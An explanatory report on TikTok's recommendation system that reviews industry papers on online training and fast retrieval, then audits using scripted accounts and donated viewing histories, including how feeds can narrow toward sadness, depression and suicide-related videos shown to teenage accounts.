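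In a one-week test, likes rose by 8.2%, follows by 13.6%, and "effective views" (views longer than a set threshold) by 1.28%. The new system did no better than the old one at the start of a session, when it had no recent reactions to use, but it did better as people watched more. These gains were in addition to any from online training, which Kuaishou's server model already used.

Recent actions explain only part of the improvement. The phone also had more videos to choose from, and it searched for a good order for the next few videos instead of picking only the best next one. Without that search, effective views rose by 0.91%. In a test on stored data, removing the recent viewing history lowered the AUC for effective views from 78.84 to 78.46. This 0.38-point drop is close to the largest gain from online training in the Criteo replay, though the two datasets are very different.

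Pinterest got large gains by feeding users' recent actions to a model whose parameters were days old. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes this ranking model, which takes each user's last 100 actions as input. Compared with a version without this history, it increased saves by 11% and time spent by 2%, and people hid 10% fewer images. Saves rose by 17% among less active users, about whom Pinterest knew little else.

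Pinterest retrained TransAct from scratch twice a week, which was enough to keep engagement steady. When engineers left the model unchanged, its advantage shrank over two weeks as its parameters went stale. TikTok would probably need to retrain more often because its trends move faster. A successor, *TransAct V2* (2025), combines users' recent actions with a much longer history and also raised engagement in live tests.

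Using recent actions also narrowed the feed, reducing the number of broad interests that each person saw by 2% to 3%. Xia and colleagues warn of a "rabbit hole effect" in which the model recommends more of whatever the user has just engaged with. A feed can therefore narrow within minutes even if the model's parameters change only twice a week. They reduced the problem by hiding each user's latest actions during training, going back a random period of up to 24 hours, so that the model also learned to use older ones.

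### Fresh candidates

Douyin's retrieval stage searches about a billion videos using an index that groups similar ones. It finds the groups that suit the user and takes candidates from them. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (Bin, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Douyin's older indexes took one and a half to two hours to rebuild, and another took an hour. The groups stayed fixed until a rebuild finished, even if a new trend was spreading quickly.

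The basic version of the replacement has about 16,000 groups. Whenever the model trains on a viewing, it assigns the video to the group with the closest embedding and stores that assignment immediately. Each group's embedding shifts to follow the videos in it. Videos that few people see would rarely get a new assignment this way, so a separate process runs every candidate through the model to check its group. The whole cycle takes five to ten minutes, the time needed to export the model.

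An early version improved results at first, then got steadily worse. Its training penalised any distance between a video and its group, which tended to lock videos in place even though the groups' topics changed from day to day. The engineers replaced that penalty with a training target that lets each video's embedding move independently, and the groups then adjust to the videos.

In live tests on Douyin, switching individual retrieval methods to the new index raised watch time by 0.034% to 0.127%. The gains are small partly because Douyin combines hundreds of retrieval methods, so each one supplies only a fraction of the feed. Speed may not explain all of the gain, because the new index also spreads popular videos more evenly across groups. In one of the old indexes, a single group supplied over 100,000 of the 500,000 candidates. Compared with another older index, the new one gave videos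 with 10,000 to 100,000 views about 2% more exposure and those with over 100 million about 1% less. The new index also overlaps with online training, because its groups learn from live data.

*Pixie* (2017) reports a much bigger effect at Pinterest. Replacing one offline source of candidates with real-time retrieval raised saves per image by 50%. But Pixie searches for images related to the user's latest actions, so the test changed both the inputs and the way Pinterest found candidates.

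### Updated parameters

More recent tests with ByteDance data suggest that fresh parameters can matter more than they did in Monolith's replay. Yu and colleagues, from Hong Kong Baptist University and ByteDance, compared a model that received no updates with one updated every ten minutes and averaged the AUC over an hour. Without updates, AUC was 1.29% lower on ByteDance's data and, on two public datasets, 2.24% lower for Criteo and 0.19% lower for Avazu.

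The Criteo loss is nearly five times the largest gap that Liu and colleagues found on Criteo data, probably because Yu and colleagues started from a model saved on the first day, while Monolith's model had trained on five days of data. A model with so little training may benefit from more data even if the data aren't fresh. The results for Criteo and Avazu also differ more than tenfold, so it is risky to apply any of these figures to TikTok.

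Yu and colleagues also found that frequent transfers are harder than Monolith's example of 400 MB a minute suggests. In a ByteDance production system, more than 10% of the embeddings changed within ten minutes. In a simulation with 50 terabytes of embeddings, sending all the changes every five minutes took more than 60 minutes of transfer time per hour on one dataset, so the updates could not keep up. They instead train small corrections on the serving machines, where ByteDance's processors were never more than about 20% busy. On ByteDance's data, this method gave an AUC 0.12% higher than transferring all the changes.

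YouTube tested the effect of delay by slowing down part of a live system. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a method for trying out new videos on groups of users with similar tastes. The method tracks how well each video has done with each group, and favours videos that have done well or that it has too little evidence to judge. The median delay before a user's reaction affected these choices was normally 45 minutes, partly because the system had to wait for people to finish watching.

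| Added delay | Clicks per showing | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | −2.82% | −11.82% |
| 40 minutes | −4.40% | −22.84% |

The reward, which combines several measures of satisfaction and engagement, fell because the system was slower to detect which videos were doing badly. For example, if a bad video gets 100 trial showings a minute, a 20-minute delay means it is shown 2,000 more times before the system reacts.

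These losses apply only to the videos being tested, which YouTube shows in a very small part of its traffic. The model that sorts users into groups is exported only once a day. Fast updates matter most for new videos, because a few minutes of reactions can multiply the data the system has on them but add almost nothing to its data on a video with a million views.

### Interface and exploration

ByteDance and Kuaishou both use online training, and *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes another large system that trains its most time-sensitive models on live data. It is therefore hard to credit online training alone with TikTok's success over its rivals.

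Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks TikTok's advantage doesn't come from its algorithm. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues from TikTok's own description, leaked documents and outside studies that its recommender is standard. He finds a secret breakthrough implausible because companies keep up with the field by sharing their research.

His explanation starts with how often recommendations fail, since only about 5% of views on TikTok lead to a like. On YouTube, someone who picks a bad video has to go back and look for another, but on TikTok they swipe past it almost without noticing. TikTok's algorithm would therefore seem better than an equally accurate one on YouTube. Swiping also suits short, vertical videos that people can watch while holding the phone in one hand, and TikTok had all of these features from the start.

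A bad recommendation barely inconveniences the user, so TikTok can explore by showing videos that will probably fail but might reveal a new interest. Narayanan says every upload seems to get a minimum number of views, and those that do well go to larger and larger audiences. Competitors could easily change their algorithms to do the same, but Instagram's biggest creators had spent years building followings and would rebel if followers suddenly mattered less.

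A study of about 350 users gives some support to the claim about exploration. The Independent's *Researchers seek to unravel secrets of TikTok’s addictive algorithm* reports that a third to half of the first 1,000 videos reflected TikTok's predictions of what users liked, so at least half might be exploration. However, according to the University of Washington (2024), the researchers counted a video as exploration if it had no link to videos the user had already seen. Such a video could be a deliberate experiment or a poor guess.

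Narayanan's argument explains why TikTok differs from its rivals better than online training does. The two explanations are compatible, though, and he doesn't discuss how quickly the model learns. Exploration means constantly trying out videos with very few views, and the YouTube test shows that this harms recommendations more when the model learns slowly. TikTok's interface also helps, because the system can detect from a swipe within seconds that a trial has failed. Fast updates probably let TikTok explore more without showing people as many bad videos. The size of that benefit is unknown, because ByteDance has not published a test of TikTok's feed with faster and slower updates.

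## Tests with automated accounts

ByteDance's papers report how well its models predict reactions, but not what the feed then shows a particular person. Outside researchers have mostly studied this by opening new TikTok accounts and following a fixed rule about which videos to watch and which to skip. A script usually applies the rule, though in some tests a person does. Because the researchers choose the behaviour and record the videos, they know what an account did before its feed changed.

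### The account drawn to sadness

The Wall Street Journal published the best-known of these tests in July 2021. Its reporters created over 100 accounts and gave each an age, a location and a set of interests, but never entered the interests into the app. According to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, the accounts expressed their interests only by pausing on videos or rewatching them. The software running the accounts picked those videos by looking for matching hashtags and using AI to recognise matching images.

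One account, kentucky_96, had sadness and depression as its interests. 9to5Mac quotes the Journal's description of what happened:

| Videos so far | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 | Less than three minutes in, the account watches a 35-second video about losing people, twice |
| 38 | About four minutes later, TikTok shows it another sad video, about a breakup |
| 57 and 60 | It watches videos about heartbreak and emotional pain |
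| About 80 | After 15 minutes, the feed turns to relationships. The account skips several of these videos but stops for ones about depression and anxiety |
| 224 | After about 36 minutes of watching, videos about depression and mental health outnumber those about relationships |

The Journal also reported that after the first 36 minutes and 224 videos, 93% of the videos in the feed were about sadness or depression.

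The account averaged under ten seconds per video, so it skipped most of what it saw, and those skips also gave the recommender information. The early videos were consistent with an interest in breakups, but the feed moved away from that topic after the account skipped several videos about love and dating.

According to the Journal, TikTok learned many of the accounts' interests in under two hours and some in under 40 minutes. The account Kentucky_96 was among the faster cases. The reporters chose this account to illustrate the process, so other accounts' feeds may have narrowed less.

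### Accounts registered to teenagers

In September 2021 the Journal reported on 31 accounts with registered ages of 13 to 15, which it had run for several months. Evans (2021) writes that the accounts received thousands of videos about drugs, alcohol and sex, including at least 569 about drugs on one supposed 13-year-old's account. IBTimes' *How TikTok’s Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops* reports that more than 90% of another account's feed was at one point about bondage and sex. TikTok said at the time that it did not differentiate between videos served to adults and minors. These figures come from the accounts with the most extreme results, so they show what the feed could serve to a 13-year-old rather than what most of the 31 accounts received.

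For an article on eating disorders that December, the Journal changed the viewing rule partway through the test. Psychiatry Redefined describes 12 accounts registered to 13-year-olds that watched videos about alcohol, gambling and weight loss, then switched abruptly to weight loss alone. The number of weight-loss videos rose sharply in response. This is better evidence that viewing affects recommendations than a feed observed under a single rule, because each account's feed can be compared before and after the switch, when its registered age stayed the same and only its viewing changed.

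In December 2022, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Deadly by Design*, which included a much smaller test. Good Morning America reported that researchers opened eight accounts with a registered age of 13 in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, and recorded the first 30 minutes of recommendations on each. They paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. Four of the accounts had "loseweight" in their usernames, which the group treated as a sign of a vulnerable user.

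The four ordinary accounts received a video about body image or mental health every 39 seconds on average, or about 46 in half an hour. That category includes videos that don't explicitly promote eating disorders. The group also reported that suicide content appeared within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content within eight minutes. The Independent noted that each of those times comes from one account.

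The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that the "loseweight" accounts received three times as many harmful videos as the ordinary ones, and concluded that TikTok targets vulnerable teenagers. Four accounts of each kind are too few to establish that the username caused the difference. An account that happens to be shown two eating-disorder videos in its first minutes and likes both will receive more of them whatever its username is.

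The time until a harmful video first appears is also a poor measure of personalisation. A researcher told the Mozilla Foundation that his team had seen an account receive anxiety and depression content after 67 seconds. But in a later test by Amnesty International, all three accounts received sad videos within five minutes, before they had expressed any preference. Some sad videos are popular, so a new user may see one by chance. A lasting rise in the share of sad videos is better evidence of personalisation.

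Amnesty International reported that in its 2023 test, almost half of the videos shown to its automated accounts after five to six hours were related to mental health and potentially harmful. That was about ten times the volume shown to accounts with no interest in mental health, which implies a normal level of around 5%. Researchers also ran one account by hand in each of Kenya, the Philippines and the United States, rewatching any video on mental health. After 3 to 20 minutes, more than half of the videos in those feeds were about mental health struggles.

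### Copying a viewing history

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the work in France. In July and August 2025 a researcher ran three accounts registered to 13-year-olds for three to four hours each, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping the rest. Within 15 to 20 minutes all three feeds consisted almost entirely of videos on mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared in two of the feeds within 45 minutes and in the third in under three hours.

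The researchers then tried to measure how strongly the feed responds to a known amount of sad content. They took the viewing history of one of these accounts and had new accounts watch its first 150 videos, each for as long as the original account had. Other accounts watched longer portions, up to the whole history. The researchers waited 30 minutes, then requested 201 recommendations for each account without sending back any reaction, so that the measurement would not alter the feed. They used 12 accounts, including some that had watched only harmless videos.

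When sad or depressive videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of its history, such videos made up almost 13% of the new recommendations. When they made up 7.6% of the history, they made up 16% of the recommendations. Amnesty takes this as evidence that the system multiplies a child's exposure to such videos. It does, but this doesn't show that the system exaggerates the child's interest, because the 4.9% is a share of the whole history, including every video the account skipped.

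Suppose an automated account is shown 100 videos. It watches five sad videos and ten others on mental health twice each, and skips the remaining 85. Sad videos are then 5% of what the account was shown but a third of the videos it chose to watch. If sad videos later make up 13% of the feed, their share has moved only part of the way from 5% to a third.

Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of the recommendations in the automated test, well below the level in the feeds run by hand. Amnesty International suggests the share was lower because some of the original videos had disappeared from TikTok by then, and because a phone in normal use may send the company more information. Stricter coding may also have lowered the share, since the researchers left out any video whose category reviewers disagreed on.

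### Comparing accounts that behave differently

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to copy an account's viewing history. Instead of replaying the videos, the team, which included two Northeastern University researchers who had assisted Amnesty, recorded the messages that the TikTok app sends to the company's servers, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them again. To check the method, they let an account watch cooking videos from the feed and copied its history to four others. These four then received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history did. The copies had never searched for, liked or followed anything, so a record of what an account watched and skipped is enough to personalise its feed.

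In the main experiment, accounts first watched 25 search results on a topic and then 200 videos from the feed, finishing those on the topic and skipping the others. ChatGPT judged the topic from each video's description, and agreed with human reviewers about 94% to 96% of the time. Later the researchers copied the accounts and had some of the copies skip the topic for 200 videos, while others marked each such video "Not interested". Finally, some of these accounts started watching the topic again. The researchers ran this five times per topic and counted the runs in which such an account received significantly more of the topic than one that went on rejecting it:

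| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after watching | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Topic returned after "Not interested" | 2 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In a separate test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used "Not interested", which was close to the share for an account with no history. Both ways of rejecting the topic worked in this setting but took persistence, and "Not interested" was more effective than skipping, though less convenient.

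In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) tracked 42 automated accounts for about a week each, or roughly 3,000 videos. The accounts were programmed to show an interest in gaming, food or both. They rewatched and liked matching videos, followed the creators, and skipped other videos after 5% to 10% of their length. The share of matching videos started to rise after an average of 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Over the whole test, gaming videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming accounts, and food videos made up 52% of the feed for food accounts. Food made up about 3% of the feed for gaming accounts.

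About a third of the feed stayed off-topic even in the strongest cases, and the matching videos didn't come in long runs. On gaming accounts, the chance that the next video would be about gaming was 68% after a gaming video and 67% after any other. The feed behaved almost as though it drew each video from a mixture of topics without regard to the previous video, and the mixture changed during the first hour or two.

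Comparison accounts can also reveal changes that have little to do with an account's interests. The Journal had observed that as its feeds narrowed, they moved from very popular videos to ones with fewer views. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran pairs of accounts early that year. One account in each pair was neutral, giving no special attention to any video. The average popularity of the videos fell by 18% to 66% on the neutral accounts too. In one comparison, it fell by 38% on the neutral accounts and only 2% on those that watched some videos for longer. Falling view counts are therefore weak evidence that a feed has adapted to someone's interests.

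The same researchers tried to repeat earlier academic tests and got different results. A 2022 study had found that following a creator affected the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. The overlap in hashtags between two accounts with identical behaviour had also dropped, from about 35% to 10%. But most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing from the data TikTok supplied, perhaps because the researchers used the website instead of the phone app. The recommendation system may never have used those actions. The comparison between signals is therefore unreliable, but the effect of watch time is well supported because the Journal, Amnesty and Northeastern tests all found it using different methods.

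### More extreme or only more uniform

The tests provide much more evidence that a feed can fill up with one theme than that its individual videos become more extreme. Amnesty's French accounts were shown more suicidal content in their third and fourth hours, but they had been rewatching such videos whenever they appeared, because their viewing rule covered the most troubling videos as well as the merely sad ones.

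Narrowing alone can greatly increase the harmful content in a feed. Suppose that a constant one in 20 sad videos expresses suicidal thoughts. If sad videos make up 4% of a feed, about one video in 500 will express suicidal thoughts. If they make up half of the feed, one in 40 will. The user then sees over twelve times as many such videos, even though the system does not favor them over other sad videos.

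Amnesty's automated test fits this explanation better than one in which the system favours extreme content, because the feed responded less to self-harm videos than to sad ones. However, TikTok's moderators also remove self-harm content, which could hide a ranking bias towards it.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) looked for a shift in political and scientific opinions. The researchers ran 68 accounts with US locations for up to 16 days, about an hour a day. The topics were the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change and US politics. A language model classified each video's topic and stance from its description and audio transcript. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked videos that agreed with their assigned side.

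Accounts interested in one side of US politics kept receiving mostly videos from that side, with no shift in either direction over time. Four more accounts watched both sides equally, and the political videos they received went from about 85% left-leaning at the start to 90% at the end. Pecher and colleagues caution that events in the United States at the time could explain this. Their test also measures only which side a video takes, so it would not detect a feed replacing calm arguments with furious ones for the same party.

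The Journal later tested accounts registered to 13-year-olds by having them linger on videos of the war in Israel and Gaza. Some received highly polarised videos within hours, according to the article published by To Vima. That shows such material can reach a young user quickly, but to show that recommendations grow more intense over time, researchers would need to rate the intensity of every video and compare early recommendations with later ones on the same theme.

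### Updated parameters or recent history

None of these tests can show whether online training caused a feed to change. Kentucky_96 received its second sad video about four minutes after finishing the first. That was long enough for a minute-level parameter update, but the new entry in the account's viewing history could have changed the recommendations without one.

The viewing history more likely explains the recommendations in a new account's first few minutes, because a new user may not yet have passed Monolith's threshold for an embedding. The videos' embeddings already reflect the reactions of many other people. Even a model whose training had stopped that morning could use those embeddings to match a new user's short history to similar videos, much as Pinterest's model responded to recent actions between its twice-weekly retrainings.

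Amnesty waited half an hour before collecting recommendations, which left enough time for the system both to update its model and to process each account's history as an input. A more revealing test would give accounts identical histories, then request recommendations for some within seconds and for others after 30 minutes. If the early feeds were already fully personalised, minute-level model updates could not have caused the personalisation. A difference between the early and late feeds would be harder to interpret, because the system might also need time to process the histories. Neither Amnesty nor Kaplan and colleagues reported such a test.

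### TikTok's objection

IBTimes reported that TikTok told the Journal the newspaper's experiment "in no way represents the behavior and viewing experience of a real person". Real people have several interests, and few will spend hours rewatching every sad video and skipping everything else. The researchers largely accept this. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see the same degree of personalisation, and Amnesty does not present its viewing rule as fully typical.

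Because of this objection, researchers can't use the percentages as estimates for ordinary users. The 93% describes an account that showed interest only in sad videos, and running more accounts like it could not show how many people watch that way. Researchers need real users' viewing histories for that.

Varied interests change what a feed shows, but they don't always keep it broad. The feeds of the Journal's accounts with diverse interests also narrowed quickly, according to 9to5Mac. The accounts that Baumann and colleagues gave two interests received as much matching content as the gaming accounts, about 67%. Gaming accounted for 49 percentage points of that and food for only 18.

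A harmless interest can sometimes protect a user by crowding out a contested topic. Pecher and colleagues gave 32 accounts an interest in cooking as well as one of their contested topics, and cooking soon took over almost entirely. Another 32 accounts started with only the contested topic but watched cooking videos whenever they appeared. In this second group, the eight accounts for each topic together received 6 videos on climate change and 126 on vaccines over 15 days, compared with 735 on the flat earth and 5,117 on US politics. Someone who lingers on a few vaccine videos and also enjoys recipes may therefore see the vaccine videos fade, while an interest in politics is more likely to last. Kentucky_96 and Amnesty's French accounts had no strong harmless interest, so their results can't show whether videos about sadness would also have faded.

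Scripted accounts can also understate the effect. Most people who care about a subject also like, save and comment on videos and follow creators, which gives the system more evidence than watching alone. TikTok may also treat suspicious accounts differently. Baumann and colleagues had planned to use accounts without any interests for comparison, but TikTok removed them. It also banned 20 of the accounts run by Mosnar and colleagues during or after their test.

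The conditional finding still holds despite this objection. If an account lingers on a theme, the feed usually supplies much more of it, often within the first 200 videos, even without a like or search. This matters most for people whose behaviour is unusual. A depressed teenager may well stop for one sad video after another, and other users' different habits don't protect that teenager. TikTok seemed to recognise this when it told the Journal it was looking for ways to stop "even highly unusual viewing habits from creating negative cycles". It challenged the Journal's method but later announced changes to users' controls over the algorithm, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*.

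At least one real user's feed narrowed to much the same themes as kentucky_96's. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) describes an internal TikTok document, first reported by Bloomberg, about an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in early 2022. He had watched 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day, and 73% of them had themes such as sadness, depression and personal struggles. The document cannot show how common such feeds were or what part this one played in his death.

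## What real users' viewing histories show

Researchers can study ordinary people's feeds by asking them for their viewing histories, a method called data donation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the personal data a company holds on them. TikTok users, including Americans, can request their data in the app's settings, download the file a few days later and share it with researchers.

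### What a donated file contains

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first large collections of TikTok viewing histories. Early in 2022, the researchers recruited 347 people through Twitter and Facebook, paid them $5 to $20 each, and received records of 9.2 million video views. Their software removed private messages and contact details before any data left the donor's device. They rejected 31 duplicate donations from people hoping for a second payment.

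The file gives a link to each video and the time the user started it, but not how long they watched. Researchers infer this from the gap before the next video. If one video starts at 20:00:05 and the next at 20:00:17, the user probably watched the first for 12 seconds. A gap of an hour probably means the user put the phone down, so Zannettou and colleagues treated any gap over 105 seconds as a break. This leaves the last video of every session without a usable watch time. Researchers look up each video's length and description online, but about 17% of the videos in this study were no longer accessible.

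### More viewing, same completion rate

The participants watched 45% of videos to the end and abandoned 24% before the one-fifth mark. They watched an average of 107 videos on the first day of their records and consistently more than 200 a day after 80 days. Their average daily time on TikTok rose from 29 minutes to over 50 after 120 days, but the share of videos they finished hardly changed.

Zannettou and colleagues had expected that share to rise as the system learned people's interests. They suggest that completion may be too hard to predict, or that TikTok mixes in weaker videos to keep people swiping, much as irregular wins keep a gambler playing. Their data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A more ordinary possibility is that someone who watches twice as many videos gets further down the list of suitable ones, so better predictions might only stop the completion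 rate from falling.

The researchers measured the growth in viewing only among people who kept using TikTok. They accepted only active users with at least three months of history, which excluded anyone who had tired of the app and left, and they counted only the days on which each person opened it. Only 26% of participants had 120 days of records, although viewing also rose when the researchers analysed that group alone.

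The Washington Post later found a similar rise among American users. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. If the Post classed people by how much they watched at the start, some of the increase among light users is to be expected, because people who happen to watch less than usual in the first week will usually return to their normal level.

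### How much of the feed past behaviour explains

The earlier estimate that a third to half of a user's first 1,000 videos reflect their interests comes from the same donations. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared each video with earlier ones for the 220 users with at least 1,000 videos. A video counted as personalised if, for example, it had the same creator as one of the previous 50, or shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or finished.

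Slightly more than half of the videos counted as personalised under this test, but popular hashtags produce some matches by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, 20% still passed, and 31% passed for automated accounts that behaved at random. If a share p of the feed responds to past behaviour and 20% of the rest matches by chance, then a pass rate of 50% gives p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p is about 38%.

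Even that could be too low. A model that compares embeddings can match a user with a video that has none of the expected hashtags, and this method would count the video as exploration.

Vombatkere and colleagues also conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% in the least personalised quarter. This reasoning is partly circular, because sharing a hashtag with a liked video was one way for a video to count as personalised. People who like more videos would score higher even if TikTok ignored likes. The tests with automated accounts are better evidence on this point, and they show that watching alone is enough to personalise a feed.

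### The Washington Post's measure of stickiness

The Post asked its readers for their viewing histories and received 1,100, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* The Post's December 2025 analysis, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?*, covers 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 users in the United States. The Post sorted the videos into topics by searching their transcripts and on-screen text for keywords.

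The Post measured how "sticky" a topic was by comparing the number of videos on it among the 50 before a given video with the number among the 50 after. It averaged the change separately for videos that users watched almost completely (at least 90%) and for those they skipped. If watching a cat video were followed by an average gain of 0.26 cat videos in the next 50, and skipping one by an average loss of 0.20, it would take 1.3 skips to offset one viewing.

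The Post's actual ratio was 1.3 skips per finished video for cats and for politics, and 2.2 for mental health, a category that included ADHD and autism as well as depression and anxiety. Skipping two or three mental health videos only cancels the effect of finishing one, and does not remove the topic from a feed. If the effects simply add up, someone who has finished 40 such videos needs 88 skips to get back to where they started, compared with 52 for cats.

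The ratio also determines what happens to a topic that someone watches only some of the time. At 2.2, the topic grows if the person finishes more than 1 in 3.2 of its videos, or 31%. At 1.3, they have to finish more than 1 in 2.3, or 43%. A person who finishes 35% of the videos on both topics would see more and more mental health videos while the cat videos disappeared. Amy Russell, a 35-year-old who shared her data, described almost exactly this. TikTok had helped her recognise her ADHD, but after she was diagnosed, she couldn't get rid of the ADHD videos by scrolling past them. She said the cat videos she wanted "disappear really quickly".

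Nobody outside TikTok knows why mental health is stickier. Stevie Chancellor, who studies AI at the University of Minnesota, suggested that people who see a lot of these videos may stay longer or spend more money later, or that the effect may be unintended. Laura Edelson of Northeastern University, who worked with the Post on related research, thought people might want the topic only sometimes. That could produce the effect even if TikTok doesn't treat the topic differently. If many people skip such videos one day and finish them the next, a model trained on everyone's reactions would learn that a single skip is weak evidence of lost interest.

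The measure may also exaggerate the difference. A person who finishes one ADHD video will often finish the next few, and all of those viewings affect the following 50 videos. If interest in mental health comes in longer spells than interest in cats, mental health will look stickier even if the feed responds to both in the same way. TikTok's spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the recommender works, but the article gives no alternative figures from the company.

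### How long an unwanted topic stays

Kaplan's experiment avoids the problem of spells of interest because its accounts started from identical histories. It supports the Post's general finding that skipping works slowly, since cooking videos' share of the feed was still about half as large for accounts that skipped them as for accounts that watched them.

"Not interested" was stronger than the earlier figures suggest. Kaplan and colleagues had the accounts that used the button watch each video on the topic before rejecting it, so one press more than outweighed a viewing. In 10 of the 15 runs, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. The researchers did not test mental health, which may behave differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder and had to stop using TikTok for a while because videos about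 her symptoms were making them worse. Clicking "not interested" no longer seemed to work for her. TikTok has since added a menu for adjusting how much users see of 12 topics, but mental health isn't one of them.

The same feed can also have the opposite problem, the "interest amnesia" that ByteDance designed Trinity to correct. A topic stays in the feed as long as the user finishes enough of its videos, but once it drops out, it gets no new reactions that could bring it back.

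### Machine coding of whole videos

Hashtags and keywords are crude guides to content. "#reddye", for example, can mean hair colour or food colouring. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2026), Masood, Kannan and colleagues had a model analyse the videos themselves. They collected viewing histories donated by 100 people, with an average of 39,000 different videos each. *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery that appears to use the same donations, reports that they were collected between November 2023 and September 2024 and that 72% of the donors were in North America.

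The coding worked as follows:

1. Video-LLaMA, an open model that processes pictures and sound, turned each of 2.65 million videos into an embedding.
2. A standard statistical method compressed each embedding to 100 numbers.
3. A clustering program sorted the videos into 100 groups with similar numbers, such as pets, make-up tutorials or people talking to the camera while cooking.

As a check on the clusters, 22 people looked at two pairs of videos and chose the pair that seemed more alike. They chose the pair from a single cluster 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Twelve of the 100 clusters had no clear theme.

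On an average day, the feed showed each person videos from about 52 clusters, but half of their viewing time went to five. About four of those five were different the next day, and over six months a person's top five clusters accounted for only about 22% of viewing time. Masood and colleagues describe this as narrow "micro-bubbles" within a longer period of variety.

This qualifies the results from automated accounts, whose feeds narrowed and stayed narrow as long as the accounts followed the same viewing rule. Real people's attention shifts, and their feeds change with it. But some of the daily change is probably due to chance. These donors watched 332 videos a day, or about six per cluster shown, so one or two long videos could put a cluster in the top five.

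The clusters also group videos partly by format. One cluster is videos of people talking into microphones, so it could include both a comedian and someone describing a suicide attempt. A feed full of despair might therefore be spread over a dozen clusters and look varied. The study is good evidence that most feeds don't settle on one kind of video, but it can't rule out a lasting emotional theme.

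### Likes, novelty and missing videos

Masood and colleagues also found no support for the common belief that liking a video immediately brings more of the same. They measured the distance between the embedding of a liked video and those of the videos shown before and after it. For scale, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and each was more than 57 from a concert video. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before it. Over 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35. The pattern was the same for shares.

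They conclude that likes do little to change what comes next. The data don't establish this, because people tend to like a video when the feed has already been showing them several of the same kind. Suppose someone's feed is normally 2% dogs, and they like the last of five dog videos in a row. Even if the like doubles the share of dogs to 4%, the next ten videos will almost certainly contain fewer dogs than the previous ten. To measure the effect of the like, researchers would need to know what the feed would have shown without it. The result is still evidence against likes having an obvious, immediate effect. Mosnar and colleagues likewise saw more varied videos at first when automated accounts liked at random, although TikTok may not have registered those likes.

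In a separate experiment on how the feed affects enjoyment, 68 people watched their own TikTok feeds in a web browser for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension secretly removed some of the videos. In the other, people tended to rate the content higher when its mix of clusters differed more from their viewing history. The correlation was small (p = 0.02), but it fits the idea that closely matching past viewing isn't the same as pleasing someone.

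Removing 5% of the videos made no significant difference. Removing 30% lowered average engagement from 5.26 to 4.79 on a seven-point scale among the 34 people who did this version online. Masood and colleagues take this as a sign that TikTok's ordering matters, perhaps because random gaps bring similar videos closer together. The test statistic implies that no participant rated the session with videos removed higher. Such a uniform response is surprising because nobody had told them about the change, and it could mean that the extension disturbed the page in a way they noticed.

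Finally, the researchers tried to predict whether a donor would watch more than a tenth of a video, which happened about half the time. Their best models were right 70% of the time, or 66% without information about the video's content. A video's content explains only a modest part of whether someone keeps watching. TikTok has far more data and presumably predicts better.

### Who donates, and what their histories leave out

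Donors volunteer, and the samples differ. Zannettou's team advertised to Americans, but 52% of those who gave their details were in Africa, where the payment was probably worth more. The Post relied on its own readers. Its figures imply roughly 75 to 90 videos per person per day, compared with 332 for Masood's donors, who were evidently much heavier users. Masood's donors were all aged 18 to 44, and Zannettou's team also recruited adults, so these studies cover few or no teenagers, who are the subject of the lawsuits and of most tests with automated accounts.

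Averages can also hide the people most at risk. About one in 11 of Russell's videos concerned mental health, far below the 93% that the Wall Street Journal reported for kentucky_96, but she still found that too many. Suppose one user in 500 has a feed as dark as that of the American teenager whose last two weeks of viewing were 73% sadness and similar themes. A random sample of 100 people would include no such users 82% of the time. A sample of 900 would probably include one or two, but their histories would barely affect the average.

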